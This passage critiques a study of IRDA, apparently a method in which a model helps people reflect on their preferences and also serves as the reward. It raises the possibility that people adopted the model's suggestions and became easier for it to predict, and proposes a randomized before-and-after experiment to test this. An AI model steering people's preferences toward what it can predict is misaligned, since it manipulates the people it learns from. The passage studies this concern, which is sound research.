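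The results for IRDA fit both the hopeful and the worrying account. People labelled the test scenarios after reading the model's suggestions. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the baseline used only what people had said before the reflective step. (The 2025 version reports the same results but implies that the baseline was also given the clip from step 5.) If the suggestions changed someone's mind, the baseline was predicting new opinions from old explanations, and it would have done worse even if the old opinions were just as good. The same kind of model suggested the features and served as the reward, so people who adopted its suggestions may simply have become easier for it to predict.

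Blair and colleagues point out that IRDA also did better in the car study, where people's views changed less. This suggests that reflection helps people explain views they already hold, which would be a real benefit. But nine people and a borderline result are weak evidence.

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people to label scenarios before and after the conversation, and by choosing at random which features the model suggests. *Is That Clear?* (2026) uses a related design for ordinary chatbots, in which the assistant asks about two parts of a decision and leaves out a third for comparison. In the orchards, the model could mention garbage to half the participants and apples to the other half. If each group cared mainly about the feature the model had mentioned, and lost interest a week later, the preferences would have come largely from the model. If both groups reached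 similar views and still held them a week later, that would be much better evidence that reflection had helped.
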